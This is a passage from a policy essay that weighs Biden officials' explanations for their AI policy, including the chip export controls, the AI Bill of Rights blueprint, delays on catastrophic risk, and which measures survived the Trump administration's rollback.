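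Buchanan argued for considering chip restrictions in August 2020, before Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, so he can't have adopted the position to protect that investment. Because of the reimbursements, taxpayers, not a foundation, ultimately paid for his work at the White House. But Open Philanthropy was already funding CSET when Buchanan wrote his essay. Even if its money changed nobody's mind, it may well have helped determine which ideas had well-prepared advocates when Biden's staff were hiring.

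The connection with Anthropic matters more for how officials describe the controls now. Chhabra leads the company's national security policy and Buchanan advises the company, which supports the policy they both helped to create. Neither had this tie in 2020, which is another reason to give their writing from that year more weight than their recollections.

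## Why the administration did not act sooner on catastrophic risk

Some officials say they recognised AI's importance in 2021, but the White House did not ask developers about the dangers of their own models until 2023. Between them, Buchanan, Sullivan, Nelson and one of Nelson's advisers have given six explanations for the delay. They were often discussing something else, such as a colleague's good judgement or the habits of Congress, so it would be unfair to read each remark as a prepared defence.

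### What the government had done by the end of 2022

The chip controls did not limit American models. The administration's main domestic statement on AI was OSTP's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights.

Nelson and colleagues set out five principles. Automated systems should be safe and effective, should not discriminate, and should not collect more data than they need. People should know when a system is helping to make a decision about them and why it produced the result it did. Where appropriate, they should be able to deal with a human instead. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, advised OSTP for fifteen months during the drafting. In *Unpacking the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (Hendrix, 2022), he put the first principle more simply, saying that technology should work.

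The drafters deliberately avoided defining AI. Under their two-part test, the principles apply to any automated system that could meaningfully affect the public's rights, opportunities or access to critical resources and services, such as a simple formula for rejecting mortgage applicants. Venkatasubramanian argued that people stretch or shrink the definition of AI to suit themselves, so companies call a standard statistical method AI when they want to sell it but not when they would rather not discuss it. He also remarked that what counted as AI in October 2022 could change by November, and OpenAI released ChatGPT on the 30th of that month.

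The first principle in the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, published by the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, comes closest to addressing catastrophic risk. Under it, developers should test systems before deployment, look for harms beyond the intended use, and be prepared not to release a system. These steps could apply to a model that might help somebody make a pathogen, but the document was written mostly with other harms in mind. Its foreword lists biased hiring and lending, faulty systems for patient care, and the unchecked collection of social media data.

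The principles also left national security largely to others. A legal notice in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *About this Document* says the principles were not intended to limit lawful police, national security or intelligence work, and points to the separate AI principles of the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. A commercial chatbot that could help a terrorist fit awkwardly into this arrangement because it was a private company's product that posed a national security danger.

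Some other federal work had begun. Perkins Coie, a law firm, noted that Trump had ordered agencies to follow a set of principles when using AI, and that the Government Accountability Office and the Energy Department had developed frameworks for managing AI risks. NIST was writing a voluntary framework. But AI companies did not promise the White House any safety testing until July 2023.

The Blueprint was not enforceable because OSTP cannot make laws or regulations. Venkatasubramanian said OSTP staff needed lawyers present when they talked to regulators. Officials expected agencies to handle enforcement sector by sector, according to Axios' *White House's AI "Bill of Rights" enters crowded field* (2022), with the health department looking at health care and the housing department at discrimination in house prices. Nelson and colleagues also suggested that parents use the Blueprint to question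 school administrators and that workers use it to argue for better conditions.

Governing AI sector by sector works well for biased hiring systems, because an agency already polices discrimination at work. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution, who admired the approach, told Hendrix that its weakness was the gaps it left, such as insurance and much of law enforcement. The approach left a similar gap for frontier models, because a general-purpose model doesn't belong to any sector.

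### Attention

Speaking to ChinaTalk, Buchanan praised Sullivan for listening to his group even though COVID, Afghanistan and Ukraine had the world's attention. Using those crises to explain why the administration did little about catastrophic risk would be making an excuse, because it implies that the subject deserved more attention.

There is good evidence that AI was not a priority. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Sullivan in August 2025 for The Cognitive Revolution's *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*, describes AI as a relatively small part of Sullivan's work for most of his four years in office. In *How does this country do big things?* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2023), Prabhakar said that OSTP first had to show that AI required major attention from the White House, "which it is absolutely now getting". Her "now" suggests that AI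 had not always received that attention.

However, the administration did a good deal of work on AI during these crises. Buchanan's group promoted the chip controls through the withdrawal from Afghanistan and the first months of the war in Ukraine. OSTP spent a year on the Blueprint, holding public listening sessions and meeting companies, advocates and a group of high school students who campaigned on AI. So the government had some time for AI, and spent it on China and civil rights. Having wars and a pandemic to deal with is a good excuse for the president and his cabinet, but a weaker one for the AI specialists.

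### Evidence

Buchanan also says that he could not prove to anyone his 2021 hypotheses that AI would affect cyber operations, shape competition with China, and keep improving as computing power grew. The lack of proof justifies waiting if officials shouldn't act on unproven hypotheses.

However, the administration did act on catastrophic risks in 2022, when it restricted chip exports at some cost to American companies, with no more proof than Buchanan describes. He could reply that a colleague who thought AI was overrated could still support the controls because of nuclear weapons.

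Officials could have justified a safety rule for frontier models as ordinary product safety, even though they had no nuclear weapons programme to cite as a reason for it. Nelson and her colleagues argued for testing before release and independent evaluation without mentioning rogue AI in their foreword, and they had plenty of evidence of the harms they did mention. An official worried about pathogens could have made the same argument.

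A government also needs less evidence for a light measure than for a burdensome one. The weak evidence of 2021 justifies not having required a licence to train a large model, but it doesn't justify failing to ask companies what their models could do, which would have been an easy way to get better evidence.

### Process

Buchanan learned in the White House that a president's decision is not carried out automatically. He recalled that when he made a point in a meeting, a colleague replied that "Professor Buchanan" had worked out the theory, "but what we're doing here is practice". He told ChinaTalk that the theory wasn't that difficult, but getting the system to act was. This is mostly an excuse, though he turns it into a justification when he adds that some of the process was good.

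Nelson's office had the same experience with much lower stakes. OSTP announced its plan for a bill of rights in October 2021 and took a year to produce a nonbinding paper. Venkatasubramanian explained that it took time to make everyone in the government comfortable with the wording and to learn what each agency could do. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, for example, can act against an employer that uses a biased hiring system but not against the company that sells it.

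Slow procedure can explain why a proposal was delayed, but not the absence of one. Buchanan's example is the chip controls, which came out after about 20 months. If someone had proposed safety tests for frontier models in early 2021, the same pace would have had them ready before ChatGPT. For the explanation to hold, Buchanan or a colleague would need to describe a safety proposal that the agencies held up.

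The process could also go faster when the president wanted it to, as it did for the executive order. So it was slow in 2021 and 2022 partly because senior officials cared little about the subject.

### Congress

Sullivan told Labenz that on complicated subjects Congress tends to react only when there are "real world impacts". These could be a catastrophe, such as the attacks of 11 September 2001, which led to the Patriot Act, or a build-up of smaller events, such as job losses in important industries and new weapons abroad. He admitted that this was "not great", because it leaves the government trying to catch up.

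The history of US chip policy supports him. Prabhakar first worked on a report about the American microchip industry in 1984, for a research office that served Congress. She recalled that Washington then spent decades discussing the dangers of letting chip production concentrate in one part of the world. Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act in 2022, after the pandemic had closed factories in Asia and disrupted car production in Detroit.

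This excuse for the administration's own delay blames someone else, though, and it covers only what the White House could not do alone. Prabhakar said the executive order would mobilise everything the government could do "under existing law". The order relied on the Defense Production Act, which had been available to Biden since his first day in office. A permanent licensing system would probably have needed Congress, but a request for safety test results and the voluntary commitments did not.

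Sullivan was describing Congress in 2025 and did not say that its habits were why the White House had waited. If he expected Congress to do nothing until people got hurt, that was a reason for the executive branch to prepare earlier.

### Sullivan's four categories of risk

In the same interview, Sullivan said that he thinks in "quite linear and concrete terms" and has trouble with big abstractions. He sorts the effects of AI into four categories:

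| Category | Risks he named | Opportunities he named |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Cyber and biological threats from non-state groups; a military advantage for a rival country | Stronger American national security |
| Economics | Job losses; wealth and power concentrated in a few hands | Higher productivity; help with climate, energy and public health |
| Society | Misinformation and alienation | Access for everyone to teachers, doctors and personalised medicine |
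| Existential questions | A "robot apocalypse" | Superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human abilities, leading to "nirvana" |

For each risk and opportunity, he asks whether the government can take a step that would help. He thinks it should act if it can and hold back otherwise. He finds the existential questions "too imponderable at the moment" and concentrates on the other three categories.

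Labenz suspected that he took existential risk more seriously than Sullivan did. Sullivan answered that he did take it seriously but felt less equipped to deal with it than with nearer risks, such as the cyber risks of 2025. He justified putting the nearer risks first by saying that he expects solving them to "build muscles" for the harder ones.

The word "imponderable" does not fit every catastrophic risk. Sullivan put biological and cyber threats in the security category, where he thinks the government can act. They are among the main catastrophic risks, and the ones the White House asked companies to test for in July 2023. So his justification covers loss of control and human extinction, but not the lack of tests in 2021 and 2022 of whether AI could help with biological weapons. By his own rule, the government should have acted on those threats as soon as it had a useful step to take.

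His claim about muscles is plausible for some problems. A government that tests models for knowledge of pathogens can use the same staff and facilities to test whether a model tries to deceive its operators. Better unemployment insurance, another of his examples, seems less likely to help with such tests.

Labenz objected that the argument depends on having enough time. He cited *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, and the possibility of a leading developer setting off an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, within two or three years. Sullivan told The Cognitive Revolution that he had shared the scenario "extremely broadly" and called people to ask how accurate it was. Some technologists called it totally credible and others less so. He still thought that work on particular risks would leave the country better prepared for the extreme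 case, but he did not say what would happen if that case came before the work was done.

Sullivan may find the existential questions imponderable partly because so few people have made them concrete. He had asked his research assistants at Harvard for articles that examined the real risks and opportunities in depth, and they found little. After the recording, Labenz reports, Sullivan urged people who worry about AI to describe the scenarios they fear, and their plans for dealing with them, in as much detail as possible. This is sensible advice, but a national security adviser could have commissioned such work from government analysts or outside researchers, so the lack of it justified only a temporary delay.

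Sullivan was also talking about his priorities in 2025. He may have reasoned the same way in 2021, but this interview is weak evidence that he did.

### Different priorities

Nelson and Venkatasubramanian would reject the premise that the administration was inactive before 2023, since they were working on the dangers they considered important. In *Renowned tech scholar and ex-Biden official talks AI hype, White House work* (Stening, May 2023), Nelson said that misinformation, social media's harm to young people's mental health, and facial recognition surveillance had prompted the Blueprint. Other risks "very much front of mind" at the time included discrimination by algorithms that shut people out of jobs and benefits.

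Stening also asked Nelson about superintelligent AI that might subjugate or kill people. She replied that "the jury is still out on superintelligence" and that it wasn't clear what the word meant. She was not "terribly compelled" by arguments that nobody could understand or control the technology, and was a little sceptical when brilliant scientists said they had no power over their own inventions. She wanted them to use their brilliance to create a better future.

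This is a justification, and it is stronger than most of the others because Nelson has held to it consistently. OSTP set out its plan for a bill of rights in October 2021, well before anyone needed an explanation for neglecting frontier models. In March 2025, after Trump had revoked the executive order, she said in *A Conversation with Dr. Alondra Nelson on AI and Democracy* (Hendrix 2025) that the recent AI summit in Paris had moved away from a "hard safety frame", which she called narrow. By November, she was promoting "thick alignment", a broader and more inclusive version of the idea that AI should do what people want (Accelerating AI Ethics 2025).

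Journalists have sometimes obscured this consistency. The *Time* article "Alondra Nelson" presents the Blueprint as part of the White House's response to rapid changes in generative AI, but in 2021 Nelson was mostly concerned about systems that sort, rank and watch people. A reader who took the article literally might think that OSTP had tried to deal with ChatGPT's successors in 2022 and done it badly.

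The justification depends on whether her priorities were right, and there is a real case for them. People were already missing out on jobs and loans because of biased algorithms. Engler told Hendrix that although Trump's first administration had done a great deal on AI, it had never properly considered how the technology affected civil liberties, so the Blueprint filled a gap. Venkatasubramanian thought the government should ask "who's hurting", and in 2021 there were no known cases of a rogue AI hurting anyone.

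But that question is a poor way to find risks that have not yet caused harm. Someone who asked it in 2019 would have found no victims of COVID-19. The Blueprint's own test is better because it covers systems with the "potential" to affect people.

Even if Nelson was right about her office's priorities, her justification explains only why OSTP did not lead on catastrophic risk, not why nobody else did. OSTP could work on discrimination while the National Security Council worked on catastrophic risk, much as the two worked separately on the Blueprint and the chip controls.

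### Whether "we saw it coming" fits with "nobody could know"

Buchanan says that his small group saw what was coming. His remark about proof and Sullivan's use of "imponderable" could suggest that nobody could have known. The two claims sound contradictory, but they conflict only if they are about the same thing.

In 2021, Buchanan could be confident that compute would drive progress in AI and matter to the rivalry with China, yet quite uncertain whether an AI system would ever cause a catastrophe. Trends in computing supported his view of compute, but the risk of catastrophe depended on things those trends could not show, such as whether a model's knowledge of biology would be much use to someone without a laboratory. His foresight about compute doesn't show that he knew of a danger, but it gave him and his colleagues more reason than others had to investigate the risk.

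Officials' claims of foresight and surprise conflict when they are about the same thing. Buchanan expected AI to keep improving as computing power grew, so nobody who relies on his foresight can also say that the rise in AI's abilities was unforeseeable. Reed has said that most people in the White House did not see ChatGPT coming, which can also be true because Buchanan's group was a handful of people on the security side. But the administration can't take credit for that group's foresight and also use everyone else's surprise as an excuse, unless it explains why the warning did not reach Reed's side of the White House.

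Sullivan's account may also be inconsistent. He told Labenz that as national security adviser he had taken the prospect of transformative AI "very seriously", and that governments have to make policy on the basis that it might arrive within a couple of years. Planning for that possibility doesn't require knowing whether it will happen. If Sullivan already held this view in 2022, his uncertainty about existential questions cannot explain a lack of planning for them. The inconsistency disappears if he came to this view in 2024. He did not say when he did. The best hint of an early date is the classified exercise he held in 2022, which may have included AGI.

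Another of Sullivan's remarks points to an early date. Labenz asked whether alarming demonstrations, such as a chatbot that tries to help make a bioweapon, had reached him. Sullivan said that demonstrations "going back years now to early in my time" had made an impression on him, because seeing a language model work has a different effect from hearing it described. He took office in January 2021, so "early" most naturally means before ChatGPT's release. If so, he can't excuse the delay by saying he hadn't seen what the technology could do.

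Sullivan's remark is limited evidence because he was remembering events three or four years old and did not say what the demonstrations contained. Seeing a model write a passable speech, for example, would impress most people without making them think of pandemics. It would be useful to know who gave the demonstrations, what they showed, and what Sullivan asked his staff to do afterward.

### What the administration could have done in 2021 and 2022

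Buchanan calls the chip controls "robustly good" because they made sense whether or not anyone believed in AGI. Several safety measures would also have met this standard for policy under uncertainty.

Companies that make synthetic DNA can screen orders by checking whether a customer has asked for part of a dangerous pathogen. An official in 2021 could have argued for this screening without making any prediction about AI, because it also helps against terrorists who don't use AI. Biden proposed it in the executive order, and Sullivan told The Cognitive Revolution that Trump's AI plan of July 2025 had kept the proposal. Buchanan says the administration "eventually" did something for biology similar to what it had done for chips.

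Hiring would also have met the standard, because the government needed people who understood AI under almost any forecast, and new staff take time to become useful. Buchanan estimates that the government hired more than a thousand people in 2023 and 2024 to build its AI capacity. He explains that he had more control over such things in his later job, which is a fair excuse for him personally.

The White House could also have pressed agencies to comply with an order from Trump's first term that required them to report which kinds of AI they had the authority to regulate. Engler told Hendrix that only the health department took this seriously, listing twelve laws and several emerging uses, such as medical imaging. According to Hendrix, the Energy Department replied that it had no information about its use of AI, although Perkins Coie counts it among the agencies with a framework for AI's risks.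 A better answer would have been useful because the department is responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. Venkatasubramanian agreed that the agencies had failed to deliver on schedule, and suspected that poorly framed questions had made it easy for them to say little.

Finally, officials could have asked the leading developers earlier what they tested for. Biden's staff needed no new law to do this in May 2023, and OpenAI had released GPT-3 three years before. The companies might have shared less in 2021, when few voters had heard of them and no executive order was on the way, but the White House would have learned something even from a refusal.

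Sullivan or Buchanan may have done some of this in classified work that they cannot discuss. If so, the charge that the administration delayed is weaker than it looks to outsiders.

### The case that earlier action would have been premature

One can reasonably argue, however, that rules written in 2021 would have been bad ones. In September 2023, ten months after ChatGPT's release, *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray* (O'Shaughnessy, 2023) still described AI's risks, and the policies to deal with them, as often "more evolutionary than revolutionary". If that is right, a government that had rushed to prepare for superintelligence might have neglected to adapt its existing laws on discrimination and product safety.

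Defining AI would have been difficult. When the Blueprint came out, the European Union had been debating its AI Act for more than a year and, Engler told Hendrix, had still not settled what AI was. Venkatasubramanian called the attempt to define it a big mistake. American officials could have used a compute threshold instead, as they did in 2023, but they would have had to guess the number. If in 2021 they had set it at ten times GPT-3's compute, or about 3 × 10^24 operations, it would have been roughly a thirtieth of the figure in the executive order and would have applied to models that the administration saw no need to cover two years later. The interconnect limit in the chip controls shows how easily officials could get a technical parameter wrong.

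Politics was also a consideration. In October 2022 the US Chamber of Commerce, in a statement carried by WRAL TechWire, warned that parts of the Blueprint could "handcuff" American competitiveness if policymakers made them into rules. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, wanted more enforcement and no exceptions for the police or national security. The Blueprint drew both complaints even though it had no legal force, so a binding rule about dangers that most members of Congress had never heard of might have failed and made the next attempt harder.

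Sullivan made a similar argument for 2025. He thought it was very hard to be confident about the right rules when nobody knows where the technology is going. He recommended "preparation and flexibility", with the government developing rules and tools that it could use when needed.

These are good reasons not to have passed binding rules on frontier models in 2021, but they don't apply to screening DNA orders, hiring experts or asking companies questions, none of which required the government to define AI or guess a threshold. These steps are the sort of preparation Sullivan recommends, and they would have made it easier to write good rules later. No model released in 2021 or 2022 is known to have caused a catastrophe, so the delay may have done little harm. But officials could not have known that in advance, so the outcome doesn't show that waiting was a good decision.

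## What officials say the policy left behind

Biden's officials have tried to explain both what their AI policy was for and why it took as long as it did. In March 2025, Buchanan told Ezra Klein, a columnist and podcast host at *The New York Times*, that the policy had prepared the government for AI systems that would arrive after Biden left office. According to Klein (2025), in *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*, many former Biden officials had called him to describe the great work they had done, but Buchanan seemed more interested in warning people about what was coming.

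### A foundation for the next team

Buchanan expected extraordinarily capable AI systems within a couple of years, "quite likely during Donald Trump's presidency". He disliked the term AGI and wasn't sure that a system meeting the full definition would exist within about four years. But he expected something like it that could take over key parts of jobs that demand a lot of thought. The episode's title is a little stronger than what he said.

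Klein valued him as a source partly because he had no connection to any AI company. By late 2025 he was advising Anthropic, so a similar forecast from him today would carry less weight than the one he gave Klein.

He said the administration had been "building a foundation" for something that "was not going to arrive during our time in office", and did not claim that it had solved the problem. He mentioned the chip controls, the AI Safety Institute and the effort to bring AI into national defence. He also listed decisions that he and his colleagues had left to Trump's team, including whether to restrict open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and whether the safety tests that companies had agreed to should become compulsory.

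He thought the government needed a foundation because it had not paid for AI. The Defense Department had funded nuclear weapons, the early internet and GPS, so officials understood those technologies and could influence where they went. Private companies had developed modern AI, so the government would have to make a deliberate effort to understand and influence it.

### Klein's objection

Klein agreed with Buchanan that AGI was probably close. But he complained that people kept telling him the most important technology in history was two or three years away, and that "things get a little hazy" when he asked what to do about it. Everything the administration had done was voluntary, except the chip controls and the duty to share safety test results. Klein wondered whether advocates of safety and advocates of speed disagreed about anything except tone.

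Buchanan replied that a government has to understand what it is doing before it acts. He thought officials could consistently extrapolate from trends that powerful AI was coming soon and still not have a "14-point plan" for 2027 or 2028. In the meantime, he said, the government could take steps that made sense under almost any forecast, such as controlling chips to gain time and setting up an institute to build expertise.

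He is right that the two positions are consistent, because people can believe a warning without knowing exactly what damage to expect. But they would still expect whoever warned them to know how to protect them, and on some subjects the administration had not yet worked that out.

Jobs were the clearest case. Klein asked what the White House had planned in case AI put large numbers of people out of work. Buchanan said his colleagues had talked to economists in 2023 and 2024, but that any serious measure would need Congress, which was not going to act. He described the work as more of an "intellectual exercise" than a policy exercise. "Policies begin as intellectual exercises," Klein answered, and he asked whether anyone had asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to write up some options. Buchanan said no one had, because the government still had to sort out its own use of AI, which Klein called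 "slightly damning".

Klein made the stronger argument in this exchange. The administration could have written proposals for severe unemployment with little effort and without a firm forecast. Congress's inaction explains why no law passed, but not why Biden's successors inherited so few ideas. Buchanan admitted that he was dissatisfied with the usual ones, retraining and a universal basic income.

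### Geneva and the railroads

Klein also worried that the administration had made a dangerous race worse by trying to cut China off from advanced chips. Buchanan answered that the United States had opened a dialogue with China on AI at the same time, and that he had flown to Geneva to discuss safety with Chinese officials. He did not describe any agreement from the meeting.

The one later agreement came in November 2024 in Peru, when Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. In The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026), Sullivan called this "the lowest of low hanging fruit" and said that persuading Beijing had still taken a year from the two leaders' previous summit in San Francisco. He thought it mattered because it was the first time American and Chinese leaders had addressed a concrete risk from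 AI. The agreement shows that talks were possible while the controls were in force. It also suggests that agreement on anything harder would take years, which is a problem if Buchanan's forecast is right.

Buchanan gave his other example in response to Vice President J.D. Vance, who had complained at a summit in Paris that such conferences were too averse to risk. Buchanan said that early American railroads had many fatal crashes and that people were reluctant to travel on them. Railroads then adopted air brakes, standard track widths and block signalling, which warns a train that another one is on the same stretch of line. These measures were not always popular, but he credited them with making the railroad system of the late nineteenth century. He concluded that the right safety measures let people adopt a technology faster.

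Klein suggested nuclear power as a counterexample. Most nuclear accidents killed few people, but they frightened the public, and governments regulated the industry so heavily that supporters of nuclear power believe the rules stifled it. Together, the examples show that safety rules can help or hinder a technology, as Buchanan had already conceded, but they don't show which AI rules would help, as air brakes did.

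Buchanan's railroad example has another weakness as an argument for acting earlier on AI, because the safety measures he described came after the crashes. Klein summarised the Trump administration's attitude as moving quickly and fixing whatever went wrong afterwards, which is roughly how railroads developed by Buchanan's account. To argue for acting earlier on AI, he also has to show that some AI accidents could be too large to learn from.

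### Reactions to the interview

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who once worked for Klein, wrote about the same gap between warnings and proposals. In *Nobody knows what to do about AGI*, published in Understanding AI, he asked what it would mean for policymakers to take AGI seriously. With that headline, Lee spread the blame more widely than Klein did, which is fairer because Klein admitted that he didn't know how to prepare either.

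Readers on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, were harsher. In the thread *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*, one commenter said the government plainly didn't know, because anybody who grasped what the AI companies were saying would want to nationalise or ban their work. The commenter doubted that AGI was near, but thought even a 10% chance of superintelligence by 2028 was enough to justify decisive action.

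That argument is stronger than its tone suggests, because people buy insurance against small chances of disaster. However, it shows only that some costly action would be worth taking, not that nationalising the companies would make anyone safer. Another reader objected that "the government" is too large and scattered to know anything so complicated. Some teams may have understood the subject while others had barely heard of it, which fits what Buchanan and Reed have said about their colleagues.

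Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, agreed in *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI* that AGI would matter a great deal when it came, but thought Klein was too certain in declaring it imminent. If Marcus was right, Buchanan's lack of a detailed plan mattered less, because a later administration would have time to write one.

### What lasted and what didn't

Buchanan's claim can mean that officials meant to help their successors, or that they left something their successors could use. Officials could have prepared for their successors even if the successors discarded the work. But much of Biden's AI policy rested on documents that the next president could cancel on his own, so officials should not have been surprised if he did.

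| What Biden's administration left | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 |
| Chief AI officers in agencies, new purchasing practices and inventories of how agencies use AI | Trump's budget office kept many of these arrangements |
| AI Safety Institute | The Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 |
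| National Security Memorandum on AI | Still unrepealed in March 2025, according to Buchanan, who did not know its status late that year |
| Order on AI infrastructure, January 2025 | Trump revoked it in July 2025 and issued his own order on data centres |
| AI specialists hired for the government | Most had gone by April 2025 |
| Rule on AI chip exports worldwide, January 2025 | Trump's administration repealed it in May 2025 |
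| Chip controls on China | Trump's administration loosened them from July 2025 |
| Safety duties for developers of the most powerful models | The federal duty ended with the order; California passed its own in September 2025 |

The most important loss was the duty to share safety test results, which Buchanan called the closest thing to regulation that the administration had done. Thompson had raised the suspicion in Stratechery that leading companies had wanted regulation to hold back competitors. To answer that suspicion, Buchanan told Klein that the companies hadn't known the duty was coming and that not all of them were pleased.

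He added that some chief executives estimated the work at one day for one employee. A burden that small would not keep a rival out of the market, which supports his denial. But it also suggests that the duty demanded little of the companies. After Trump revoked the order, nothing at the federal level immediately replaced it.

The order's arrangements for the government's own use of AI lasted better. According to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government*, memoranda from Trump's Office of Management and Budget preserved many of the structures Biden had set up or expanded. These structures survived largely because Trump, like Biden, wanted agencies to use more AI and needed people to run the programmes.

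The AI Safety Institute tested models for cyber and biological dangers and for the risk of accidents. Buchanan called it "purely voluntary", and it had relationships with Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. The Trump administration removed "safety" from its name, and the Commerce Department described its work more in terms of standards and American competitiveness, but it remained the industry's point of contact for voluntary testing. The institute is the best federal example of what Buchanan meant by a foundation, because Trump's officials could change its purpose without finding new experts and starting again.

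Biden's policy also seems to have influenced a California law that his officials didn't write. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act in September 2025. It requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Biden's order, which suggests that the order gave legislators a way to decide which models to cover. Trump can't revoke a state law by executive order, so the idea may last longer in California than it did in federal policy.

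The memorandum on national security is harder to judge. Buchanan told Klein that it signaled to AI companies that the government wanted to help them protect their models from theft, but that his team had little time to build on it before leaving. He made a similar point to ChinaTalk about the intelligence agencies, noting that Biden signed the directive in October 2024 "and then we were all out by January."

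Sullivan's recollections suggest that the administration was partly responsible for the shortage of time. He told The Wire China that even before ChatGPT's release he and his colleagues "had conviction" that AI would transform "basically everything". If so, they had more than two years to prepare the security agencies, but they issued the directive less than three months before Biden's term ended.

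Sullivan told The Verge in January 2026 that his successors had largely abandoned the safety agenda but kept working on the risk that AI could help people make biological weapons. He also praised them for giving AI high-level attention and for Pax Silica, an initiative in which the United States works with friendly countries on chip technology. His compliments are fairly good evidence because they come from a political opponent, and they suggest that concern about biological weapons survived the change of government better than most of the safety policy did.

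### The people the government hired

Official figures from the time are much lower than Buchanan's estimate of more than a thousand AI hires in 2023 and 2024. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, cites a White House count of 250 AI practitioners by October 2024. The task force in charge planned to hire more than 500 additional experts between September 2024 and September 2025. Even if it had met that target, the total would probably have been well short of a thousand.

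The numbers may cover different groups. "AI practitioners" sounds like engineers and data scientists, and Buchanan may have included lawyers, policy staff and others whom agencies hired outside the main programme. But he gave his figure from memory a year after the event, and qualified it with "probably". The count of 250 is better evidence for the number of technical specialists.

Bennett (2025), in *Trump Pushes Out AI Experts Hired By Biden*, reported that Biden's officials had persuaded more than 200 AI experts to join the government. Former officials told TIME that these experts had worked on shortening Social Security waits, simplifying tax filing and helping veterans track their medical care, and that the new administration quickly pushed most of them out. Angelica Quirarte, who had recruited technologists for Biden, said she had helped hire about 250 people and that only about 10%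 remained, which would be about 25 people, according to The Independent.

These accounts come from people who had built the programme and were angry to see it dismantled, so independent figures would be useful. But Brookings' *How DOGE’s modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* supports the broad picture. It describes how the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Musk's cost-cutting team, removed technical staff whom the administration needed for its own AI plans. Trump's officials then began a new drive to recruit technologists on fixed terms.

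Executive Order 14110 created the AI and Tech Talent Task Force, which was behind Biden's AI hiring, according to its *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* (2024). Reed's office helped convene the task force. The hiring programme was therefore tied to an order that Trump revoked on his first day, and new federal employees are usually easier to dismiss than established ones.

Buchanan was also worried about the intelligence agencies, which he told ChinaTalk had lost some of the people who best understood AI. He named Vinh Nguyen, formerly chief AI officer at the National Security Agency, as one the administration had fired. These departures probably did more lasting damage to the foundation Buchanan described than some of the revocations did, because a government can rewrite a memorandum in a few weeks but needs much longer to find staff who can carry it out and get them security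 clearances.

### The rollback Sullivan did not expect

The chip controls were the administration's strongest claim to foresight, and for several months Trump kept the most important part of them. In January 2025, days before leaving, Biden's officials issued a rule limiting exports of AI chips to much of the world. Nvidia, which usually left such arguments to trade associations, attacked the administration directly (Fortune, 2025). Trump's officials repealed the rule in May. Yet on 21 May one of his AI advisers, Sriram Krishnan, said there was still "bipartisan and broad concern" about chips going to China, according to TTNews' *Trump Team Resists Nvidia, Upholds AI Export Curbs to China*.

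In July 2025 the Trump administration decided to let Nvidia sell China the H20, a chip less powerful than its best ones. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* called this a sharp break with Biden's approach. In August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their Chinese sales in return for export licences. Jennifer Lind, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, told Fortune (2025) that "political whim" now seemed to decide what companies could export, and that this was ruinous for an export control system.

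Trump went further in December 2025 by approving sales of the much more powerful H200, with the government taking 25%. The Commerce Department issued the detailed rule on 13 January 2026, according to *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA’s H200 chips*. A speaker at a Council on Foreign Relations briefing said the H200 was six times better than the best chip then available to China and nine times above the limit in the export controls.

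Sullivan had not expected the rollback, and he admitted to The Verge that his Situation Room exercise "did not factor in" one. His comments to Bloomberg in January 2025, before the rollback, are evidence that his surprise was real. He said that technology executives "by and large" accepted the controls, and that he wasn't worried about Trump making deals with them to loosen the restrictions.

Sullivan had reason to be confident, because Trump's first administration had worked to keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China, and Sullivan thought Biden's controls had built on that policy. But he also told The Wire China that during the transition he had considered a "grand bargain" between Trump and Xi possible. Chips would have been an obvious thing for Trump to offer. Nvidia's attack that January was another warning, since it showed that at least one very powerful company did not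 accept the controls.

Sullivan can fairly say that few people predicted how Trump would behave. Still, his admission of a possible "failure of imagination" bears directly on the claim that the policy laid a foundation, because a policy meant for one's successors should allow for successors who dislike it. He now points to bipartisan support in the House of Representatives for restricting chip sales. If that support already existed when he was in office, it would have been worth asking Congress to write the main controls into law, even though Biden's officials had little faith in Congress.

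The rollback had less effect at first than the announcement suggested. The H200 rule limited exports to China to half the volume sold to American customers and required checks to keep the chips from the Chinese military. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) reports that no chips had been shipped by late February 2026. CSIS's *Export Controls* says Nvidia had received licences for limited quantities but did not expect meaningful shipments soon, because the US and Chinese governments were both restricting the trade.

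Some members of Congress, by contrast, were considering limits on renting advanced computing power remotely, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape*. Biden's officials had not restricted this in 2023. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that a later administration could reimpose the controls.

### Whether loosening the controls is a mistake

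"This decision is nuts," Sullivan told *The New York Times* about the H200. He argued that China has enough money, talent and electricity for advanced AI but too few good chips, and that Trump was supplying them. He told *The Verge* that chips also determine how widely a country can offer its models. Chinese companies such as Tencent and Alibaba had struggled to build data centres abroad, he said, and now they could use American chips to serve Chinese models to the rest of the world.

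He does not think American companies need the Chinese market. When the first controls came out in 2022, Nvidia warned of heavy losses. He recalled that Nvidia was worth less than $400 billion then and trillions three years later. He expects sales to China to help Nvidia briefly and then strengthen a Chinese competitor, as he thinks happened to Tesla.

Buchanan had made the same point about Nvidia's success to Klein, who told him to answer "the strong version of the argument, not the weak one". The strong version is that losing a large market reduces a company's sales even if it does well elsewhere. Buchanan accepted this and said that the gain in national security was worth the cost. That is a better defence than citing the share price, which shows only that Nvidia prospered despite the controls.

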